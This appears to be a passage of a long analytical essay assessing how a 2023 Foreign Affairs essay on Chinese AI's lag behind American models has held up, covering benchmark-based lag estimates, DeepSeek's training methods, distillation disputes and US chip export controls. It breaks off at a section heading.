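# How Jenny Xiao and her co-authors' 2023 assessment of Chinese AI held up

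## What the 2023 essay claimed and the evidence behind it

"The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" is an essay by Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, published in the American magazine Foreign Affairs on 2 June 2023. It is about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that Chinese LLMs trailed American ones by years, and that fear of China was therefore a poor reason to leave American AI unregulated. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have since narrowed the gap to months. How well the essay has held up depends on the claim and on how good the original evidence was.

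An LLM's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can download and run it. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's parameters. The frontier is the level of the most capable models in the world at a given date. The lag is the time between when an American model first reaches some level of capability and when a Chinese model first does.

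### The authors and the argument they answered

Xiao and Ding, both political scientists, contributed the research on Chinese models. The essay's figures on chips come from *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a survey of 26 models that Ding and Xiao (2023) published in April through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Xiao also contributed material from a private conversation with a Chinese chief executive about censorship. She has a doctorate from Columbia University. Informa, a conference organiser that lists her as a speaker, describes her as an early employee and researcher at OpenAI who is now a partner at the venture capital fund Leonis Capital.

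In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding describes himself as an assistant professor at George Washington University. He also publishes a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. He had held the essay's general view for years. He was already arguing that people exaggerated China's prowess when Vanian (2019) reported on his work at Oxford in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*.

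Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which took competition with China seriously. Several of the people behind the October 2022 US chip export controls had overlapped there or at a White House science office, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

The argument that regulation would hand the lead to China predates ChatGPT. Transformer traces it back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Toner, Xiao and Ding quoted more recent versions from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI; and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

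In context, Altman's remark was a warning against bad regulation, made while he was asking for AI to be regulated. He told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that one "peril" was slowing American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows that Senator Peter Welch had asked him which dangers a new AI agency would have to avoid. Altman had already endorsed such an agency, along with licences for AI systems, and he then named a second danger, rules too heavy for small companies.

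Wang said the same month that the United States was in "a relatively precarious position" and had to move fastest. He had a commercial interest, since his company held lucrative government contracts, as Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington’s AI whisperer* (2023) noted. According to Fox News' *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to humanity?*, though, Wang spoke mostly about military use, and another panellist, Elad Gil, called regulation premature. A third, the actor and investor Ashton Kutcher, argued that censorship would reduce the quality of Chinese models, a point the essay made a month later. But Kutcher drew the opposite conclusion from it and warned against restraining AI too quickly.

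Schmidt best fits the description of an opponent. The essay quotes his 2021 remark that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". He told CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, that Europe's habit of regulating first was dangerous when the West faced a rival. In April 2023, he rejected a proposed six-month pause in developing advanced AI because it would "simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023), although he did want companies to agree on guardrails.

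### Six claims of different kinds

The essay runs description, forecast and advice together. They need different tests, so the table separates them.

| Claim | Kind of statement | Support in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chinese LLMs trail American ones by at least two or three years | Description of mid-2023 | Conversations with Chinese researchers; the models WuDao 2.0 and Ernie Bot |
| 2. Chinese developers depend on research done abroad | Description, plus a forecast that Chinese progress would slow if foreign progress did | Chinese labs' habit of reproducing and adjusting foreign work |
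| 3. Limited access to advanced chips holds them back | Description, plus a worry about further restrictions | 17 models trained on chips from the American firm Nvidia, 3 on Chinese chips |
| 4. Censorship and heavy rules hold them back | Description of rules in force, plus a forecast about a draft of April 2023 | Chatbots that refuse political questions; the wording of the rules |
| 5. China is not poised to surge ahead | Forecast, with no date | The four claims above |
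| 6. The United States can and should regulate AI | Recommendation | The forecast above; harms from AI; the industry's own requests for rules |

The forecast that China would not surge ahead is easier to meet than the estimate of a two- or three-year lag. If Chinese AI came within a few months of the frontier and stayed there, the estimate would be wrong but the forecast would still hold. Xiao and her co-authors also hedged, writing that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". They then recalled that Americans had overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles during the Cold War.

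China's dependence on foreign research also doesn't show how far behind it is. Xiao and her co-authors compared China to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream. If the comparison holds, it counts against China taking the lead, but a cyclist in that position can stay close for a long time.

Toner, Xiao and Ding based their recommendation not only on China but also on their doubts that regulation would slow American innovation. They wanted Congress to give legal force to principles the federal government had already drafted, such as those in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. They left open which agency should hold the authority and how to divide liability.

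### How strong the evidence was

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit with government sponsors, released WuDao 2.0 in the summer of 2021. BAAI said it had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and Forbes called it "bigger, stronger, faster AI". The three authors called the comparison misleading, and the details in Ding and Xiao support them. WuDao 2.0 was a series of models for different tasks. Its language model came in two versions. One had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3. The other had 198 billion in a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters work on any one input. No paper clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter system.

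In their April survey, Ding and Xiao wrote that WuDao's scores were not necessarily comparable with GPT-3's, because testers may have phrased their prompts to the two models differently. The June essay went further and said that the prompting had made WuDao look more capable than it was. Either version discredits a headline from 2021, but doesn't measure the gap two years later.

A more recent example was Ernie Bot, which Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented as its answer to ChatGPT on 16 March 2023. Taylor (2023), in *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*, described a presentation of slides and prerecorded material. Baidu's shares closed 6.4% lower, a loss of around $3 billion. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said the bot was close to ChatGPT or even GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but conceded in the same speech that it was "not perfect yet".

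Toner, Xiao and Ding took the recordings as a sign that the bot would do badly in live use. They added that users who later gained access found that it did poorly at basic maths and translation. The user reports are better evidence, since a launch can go wrong for many reasons. Taylor recalled that Google's chatbot Bard had made a mistake in its first advertisement a month earlier, which cut the value of Google's parent company by $100 billion.

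A larger weakness is that Baidu was only one company. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) described it as an early mover whose lead was threatened by fierce competition, and Alibaba's chairman had just confirmed a partnership with Apple. The essay mentions neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek. BAAI and Baidu were reasonable examples in early 2023, but they proved a poor guide to the Chinese developers that would matter most.

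The plagiarised literature review is even weaker evidence. In August 2021, more than 100 researchers at Stanford University published a long paper on foundation models, the class of AI systems that includes LLMs. BAAI followed seven months later with *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), which had nearly as many authors. The American AI writer Jack Clark was impressed at first. In *Import AI 290*, Clark (2022) read it as the kind of statement of intent that Microsoft or Google might make.

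Three days later, *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research* (Carlini, 2022) showed that the review copied passages from at least a dozen other papers. Carlini, the Google researcher whom the essay mentions without naming, had searched a large collection of published papers for runs of ten or more words that appeared in the review and in exactly one earlier paper. Sha Yuan, who had submitted the review on 26 March, withdrew it on 20 April.

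The copying was real, but the essay omits a caveat that Carlini added within days. He estimated that roughly 1% of accepted papers in the field copy a larger share of their text, and he asked readers not to judge this one too harshly. Toner, Xiao and Ding used the case to show that Chinese teams were straining to keep up, and repeated speculation in the Chinese-language press about students on very short deadlines. That may well be what happened, but the case is weak evidence about the quality of Chinese models, and similar lapses occur elsewhere. In 2024 two Stanford undergraduates admitted building an AI model without crediting the Chinese researchers whose work it used (Times Higher Education, *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’*, 2024).

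The estimated gap of "at least two or three years" came from Chinese AI researchers with whom the authors had spoken. People inside Chinese labs were well placed to judge, and they had some reason to admit a gap only if they saw one. But the essay does not give their number or employers, the American model they had in mind, or the ability they were comparing, so a reader in June 2023 could not have checked the estimate. It was informed opinion, and the three examples around it illustrate it but do not support the figure.

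### The survey of April 2023

Two months earlier, Ding and Xiao had reached a milder verdict. They surveyed 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, chosen mainly for their size and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They read the developers' papers, followed Chinese press and online discussion, and interviewed researchers at leading labs, some of whom had worked on the models. Besides large language models, the sample includes image and video generators and one small language model that trained on a single chip for a few minutes.

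The survey supports the essay's claims about hardware. It lists 17 models that used Nvidia chips, if Alibaba's PLUG is included, and three that used only Chinese ones. The essay repeats both figures but omits the other six models, for which the survey names no chip maker. Ding and Xiao also found signs that a shortage of computing power had hurt some projects. Huawei stopped training its PanGu-α model after 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Alibaba cut PLUG's training from a planned 120 days to 35.

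Xiao and her co-authors wrote that the top Chinese models were "not far behind" the best in the West in performance, and they gave two reasons. Larger models tend to perform better, so they used parameter count as a rough proxy for performance, and Huawei had passed GPT-3's count within a year. Chinese models had also scored well on tests. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, for instance, had set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tests.

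The essay cites the survey's chip count but omits this judgement. It gives no reason for the change from "not far behind" to "years, not months", so any explanation is inference.

Timing probably accounts for much of it. Ding and Xiao were writing in January 2023, and the newest model in their sample dated from November 2022. Their main point of comparison was GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, before the survey came out, but none of the models in the sample had been compared with it.

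Parameter count was also a bad proxy, as Xiao and her co-authors seem to have concluded by June, when they wrote that having more parameters does not in itself make one system better than another. The survey had already given reasons for that doubt in its account of WuDao 2.0 and its remark that more training data may matter as much as a larger model. Test scores were limited evidence too. Only four of the models were open to the public when Ding and Xiao wrote the survey, so they had to rely on what developers reported for most of the sample. Results on comprehension tests are also weak evidence that a model can hold an open-ended conversation as ChatGPT does.

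The two verdicts may also rest on different ways of measuring the lag. According to the survey, Yuan 1.0, a model from the Chinese server maker Inspur, used slightly more training compute than GPT-3. It appeared in October 2021, so the lag between the two releases was 17 months. But if the best Chinese models were still at about GPT-3's level in June 2023, they matched an American model that was three years old, which agrees with what the Chinese researchers had told Xiao and her co-authors. Neither the survey nor the conversations could settle how long Chinese developers would need to reach GPT-4's level.

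## How far behind Chinese models were, and how much they borrowed

Chinese developers took about 14 months to match GPT-4, according to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. DeepSeek-V2 matched it on 7 May 2024, eleven months after Toner, Xiao and Ding published their essay.

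That is well short of "at least two or three years", but a lag can be measured in two ways. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a forward-looking gap, the time the laggard will need to reach today's frontier, from a backward-looking gap, the time since the frontier was where the laggard is now. Looking forward from GPT-4, the gap was 14 months. The Chinese researchers whom the 2023 essay relied on were describing the present, so they probably meant the backward-looking gap, which was three years if Chinese models then matched GPT-3.

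Epoch's index can't show whether they were right, because its data begin in January 2023 and a lag of two or three years could not have shown up by June. But even on this reading, the estimate soon went out of date. On 2 November 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out, the Chinese startup 01.AI released Yi-34B, which scored slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo (117.3 against 116.6), a model from the family behind the original ChatGPT.

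### GPT-4 and o1

The table shows how far Chinese models lagged behind GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, based on Epoch's scores. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version in December, and DeepSeek followed with its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025.

| American model | Chinese model | Scores | Time between releases |
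|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, 7 May 2024 | 125.8 and 125.5 | 14 months |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Qwen2-72B, 7 June 2024 | 125.8 and 125.3 | 15 months |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, 19 September 2024 | 125.8 and 129.3 | 18 months |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 135.3 and 139.3 | 130 days |
| o1, 5 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 142.3 and 139.3 | 46 days |
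| o1, 5 December 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (updated), 28 May 2025 | 142.3 and 141.8 | 174 days |

Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal, so DeepSeek-V2 counts as matching GPT-4. The uncertainty is much larger than a point, with a plausible range for GPT-4 of about 119 to 130. Qwen2.5-72B is a clearer win, and using it instead makes the lag 18 months. Either way, the lag was under two years. It also seems to have been shorter than the lag after GPT-3, which Ding put at one and a half to two years.

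The shortest lag in the table, 46 days, is misleading. R1 came out that long after the full o1 but scored three points lower on Epoch's index. DeepSeek didn't match the full o1 on the index until it updated R1 in May, nearly six months after OpenAI's release. DeepSeek's own paper reported R1 slightly ahead of o1 (79.8% against 79.2%) on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both results can be right, since AIME is a single maths test and Epoch's index is an average over many kinds of task.

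The choice between o1's two release dates matters less than it seems. China had a strong reasoning model of its own 130 days after the preview, a much faster response than it had managed to GPT-4.

### Estimates since R1

In May 2025 Recorded Future, an American security intelligence company, estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind. In Epoch's series, which runs to December 2025, the gap since 2023 averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. For each day, Epoch measures how long it has been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model to date. By December 2025 no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the gap was widening again.

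Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. This is close to comparing Chinese models with American ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading American ones closed. But Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is American and open-weight, and Alibaba has kept the parameters of some of its strongest models private. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months on average. For the period since January 2026, it estimates a lag of four months, or eight points on its index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

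The lag also depends on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. A developer can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, and its questions and answers can leak into the training data.

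The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar difference when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

CAISI gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It found the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then rescaled them so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of success.

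The gap varied widely between tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition maths problems, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI has a stake in the result, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip export controls. However, it committed to its set of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate of an eight-month lag deserves more weight than DeepSeek's estimate of two months.

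The argument revived when the Chinese startup Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a stronger model, on 16 July 2026. It came third overall on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, where scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. A provisional score on Epoch's index implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

According to scaling01, the first index measures everyday usefulness better than it measures general ability, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight. Epoch's method also accounts for how hard each benchmark is. These are reasonable grounds for preferring the longer estimate, although a buyer who wants a coding assistant might sensibly prefer the shorter one.

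scaling01 also looked forward. On the trend in Epoch's scores, Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic launched in April 2026, around March 2027, a lag of 11 months. The same exercise on the Artificial Analysis index had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while on Epoch's they never did. Forecasts that differ this much are a poor basis for policy, and both assume that the recent pace will continue.

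### Where the leading Chinese models stand

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. No open-weight model had come so close to the top before.

The gap had grown again by December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days from when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. The scores came from another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. R1's lag was 130 days and Kimi K3's was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro's was 64 days when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, or 52 if the count stops at 23 October, when customers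 could first use it. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached K3.1 Pro's score, and no better open-weight model had appeared. Claude Fable 5.2 then led with 368 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337.

Results from ordinary use are less favourable to Kimi. Agent Arena ranks models on the long tasks people give them, using signals such as praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, for the Chinese news site IT Home, that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall after more than 17,500 sessions.

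Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and said it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, Bloomberg reported. Alibaba has not released the model's parameters, so Raschka's comparison of open-weight models does not cover it.

Chinese models have led on particular tests. Kimi K3, for example, beat every American model in a contest to build attractive web pages. But no Chinese model has led overall on the indexes described here. Epoch found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and American models were still ahead on Raschka's measure a year later. The essay's forecast that China was not poised to surge ahead has therefore held for three and a half years, but its estimate of the lag has not. Measured from GPT-4, the lag was 14 to 18 months, and in 2026 most estimates fell between two and eight months.

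These lags are between public releases, and developers may have had stronger models in private. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. If American companies hold models back longer than Chinese companies do, as scaling01 suspects, the true lag is longer than the published one.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

The essay's second claim was that Chinese progress relied heavily on "reproducing and tweaking research published abroad". R1 is a good test of this claim because OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret and hidden the model's full reasoning from users. OpenAI had shown only that a model could do much better at maths and programming by reasoning for longer.

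DeepSeek described its own method in the paper it released with R1. It started from DeepSeek-V3, a general model it had finished the month before, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each problem the model writes a group of answers. A program then checks them, by comparing a maths result with the known solution or by running the code. Each answer's reward r is then compared with the rest of its group:

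advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Comparing answers within the group removes the need for a second model to estimate how good each answer is, which saves a good deal of computing power.

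DeepSeek first did this without showing the model any worked examples. The result, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to more than 70% on the 2024 AIME and learned to check and revise its own work. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek added further stages:

1. It trained DeepSeek-V3's base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to maths, programming and logic, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
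3. It had the resulting model write many answers, kept the good ones, and combined about 600,000 of them with 200,000 examples of writing and other general tasks. It then retrained the base model on this collection.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The claim about dependence is half right here. DeepSeek followed a direction that OpenAI had shown to be worthwhile, and its algorithm simplifies one that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. But "tweaking" is too weak a word for what DeepSeek did, because no one had published a method for reproducing o1. DeepSeek worked out a method that succeeded, then published it along with R1's parameters.

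### Western developers building on Chinese models

The essay doesn't cover borrowing from Chinese models by developers elsewhere, which has become common. Alibaba's Qwen is the clearest case. The first Qwen models, from 2023, were modest. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 111.8 on Epoch's index, below GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qwen2-72B reached GPT-4's level a little over eight months later, and a reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025. Because most of these models were free to download and came in many sizes, developers could adapt one cheaply for their own use.

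In April 2025 Alibaba counted more than 300 million downloads of Qwen models and over 100,000 derivatives, which are models that other people made by modifying Qwen. By September it reported 600 million downloads and 170,000 derivatives. The number of derivatives is better evidence than downloads that people were building on Qwen, since one developer or an automated system can download the same model many times.

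Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service, and called the model good, fast and cheap. The American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made a reasoning model called s1 by distilling a Google model into a Qwen model. They trained the Qwen model on 1,000 examples with reasoning collected from the Google model.

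American developers who want a model they can download still have a reason to choose a Chinese one. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers worldwide do it and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. If Chinese companies owe much of their progress to distillation, they depend on American work more directly than Xiao and her co-authors supposed, since they use the models themselves as well as the published research.

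In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The figures are evidence of large-scale collection, but they don't show how much the exchanges improved any model.

In September, three US security agencies made a broader accusation against six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. According to The Next Web, the agencies described the practice as "industrial-scale".

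The most detailed public evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, having GPT-4o mini translate them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer said the approach appeals to teams short of computing power because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it.

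These examples show that the practice was open and routine. They are weaker evidence about the leading Chinese models, because most of the examples involve smaller systems or academic projects, and distillation can't transfer everything a stronger model can do.

Chinese officials replied to the American complaints at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. According to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs. It has acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so some indirect borrowing was likely.

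How much distillation matters is still disputed. The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To find when distillation took effect, scaling01 looked for a sudden acceleration, and found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. But scaling01 considered this weak evidence, because following is easier than leading and developers can train for the abilities that a popular index rewards.

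Access to American models very likely helped Chinese labs, but R1 and the later engineering work are strong evidence that distillation doesn't explain all of their progress. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, for instance, Moonshot changed part of the model's internal design so that long texts take less computation to process.

The essay also predicted that Chinese progress would slow if foreign progress did. Nobody has been able to test that, because American developers have kept improving their models. The Shanghai researchers who had distilled o1 similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

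## Whether chips, censorship and regulation held China back

Chinese developers came within months of the frontier even though American rules restricted the chips they could buy. The shortage of advanced chips has held up much better as an explanation for China's weakness than the essay's other explanation, censorship and heavy regulation. It is harder to establish how much of that shortage the American rules caused.

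### The chip export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department in effect barred sales to China of Nvidia's two strongest AI chips, the A100 and the H100, and of machines for making advanced chips. The limits on AI chips applied only to those that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia therefore cut the speed of the H100's data links by more than half and sold the result in China as the H800. Selling the H800 there was still legal when Xiao and her co-authors published their essay.

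The department closed that gap in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

The administration had stopped sales of the H20 in April, and Anthropic welcomed the move in a submission that month. The Financial Times reported in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in July that sales could resume. Chinese officials then questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

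The same thing happened with the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would allow sales. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire called the H200 the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), officials began reviewing applications case by case in January and approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

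Deliveries were still negligible in July, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The first chips arrived in August under import licences that Beijing also granted case by case. The US reportedly allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but companies had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

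By early November about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason.

Two days later, a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. The rule also extended licensing to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, citing the risk that sellers would divert chips through them to China, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

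### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek-V3, the general model from which DeepSeek made R1, came out in December 2024. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s. Most of the work was pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

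- Pre-training: 14.8 × 180,000 = 2.664 million GPU-hours
- Later stages: 0.124 million GPU-hours
- Total cost: 2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed price for renting one chip for an hour. The total covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It is therefore a fair estimate of what repeating the run would cost a company that already knew how to do it. Developing V3 cost more, so comparing $5.6 million with an American company's whole AI budget is misleading.

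Even so, the run was cheap for such a capable model, and DeepSeek explains in the report how it saved computing power. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which cuts the computation per token to roughly an eighteenth of what using them all would take.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Shorter numbers cause larger rounding errors, so DeepSeek scaled them in small blocks and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the measure of error that training tries to reduce stayed within 0.25% of its value with 16-bit numbers.

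DeepSeek also lost less time to communication between chips, which was the H800's weak point. V3's experts were spread across many servers, so its chips would otherwise have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek had them do both at once, and sent each token to at most four servers.

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per training token. The table applies it to V3, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Huawei's PanGu-α, which the 2023 survey cited as a sign of China's compute shortage.

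| Model | Chips | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α (2021) | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910s | 200 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10²² |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 Nvidia H800s | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100s | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, trained V3 with nearly 70 times as much compute as Huawei had used for PanGu-α three years earlier, so better engineering was only part of the progress since 2021. Meta used more than 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek to train Llama, but V3 still did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

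### Whether V3 shows that the controls failed

DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, because a company with inferior chips had caught up with much richer rivals. The controls may also have strengthened the Chinese chip industry. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

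Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after leading its policy research, argued the opposite in *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025). He accepted that the controls had probably pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient, but denied that this made them counterproductive. If having fewer chips were an advantage, he said, the United States should take chips away from its own companies. An efficient developer can still use more chips to run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. Brundage also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

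Brundage predicted that DeepSeek would take longer than OpenAI had to get from o1's level to o3's, because OpenAI had many more chips. He was right, since o3 was still ahead of every Chinese model on Epoch's index in December 2025, although something other than a shortage of chips could have caused the delay.

DeepSeek later gave a similar explanation for its own shortfall. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its researchers wrote that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening, partly because open models had too little compute for post-training, the stage that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek raised its spending on that stage from about 0.2% of the cost of pre-training for V3 to more than 10%. It reported that a version of V3.2 that reasoned at greater length matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro on reasoning tests.

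The researchers also admitted that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute in total. So the shortage seems to have hurt broad knowledge more than competition maths, where extra reasoning can make up for a smaller training run. DeepSeek planned to fix this weakness with more compute, which suggests that it believed this explanation, even though a company may prefer to blame its hardware.

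Brundage's reading is better. V3 is also a poor test of the later controls, because DeepSeek trained it on a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. It is stronger evidence of a gap in the first version of the rules.

### How much computing power China has

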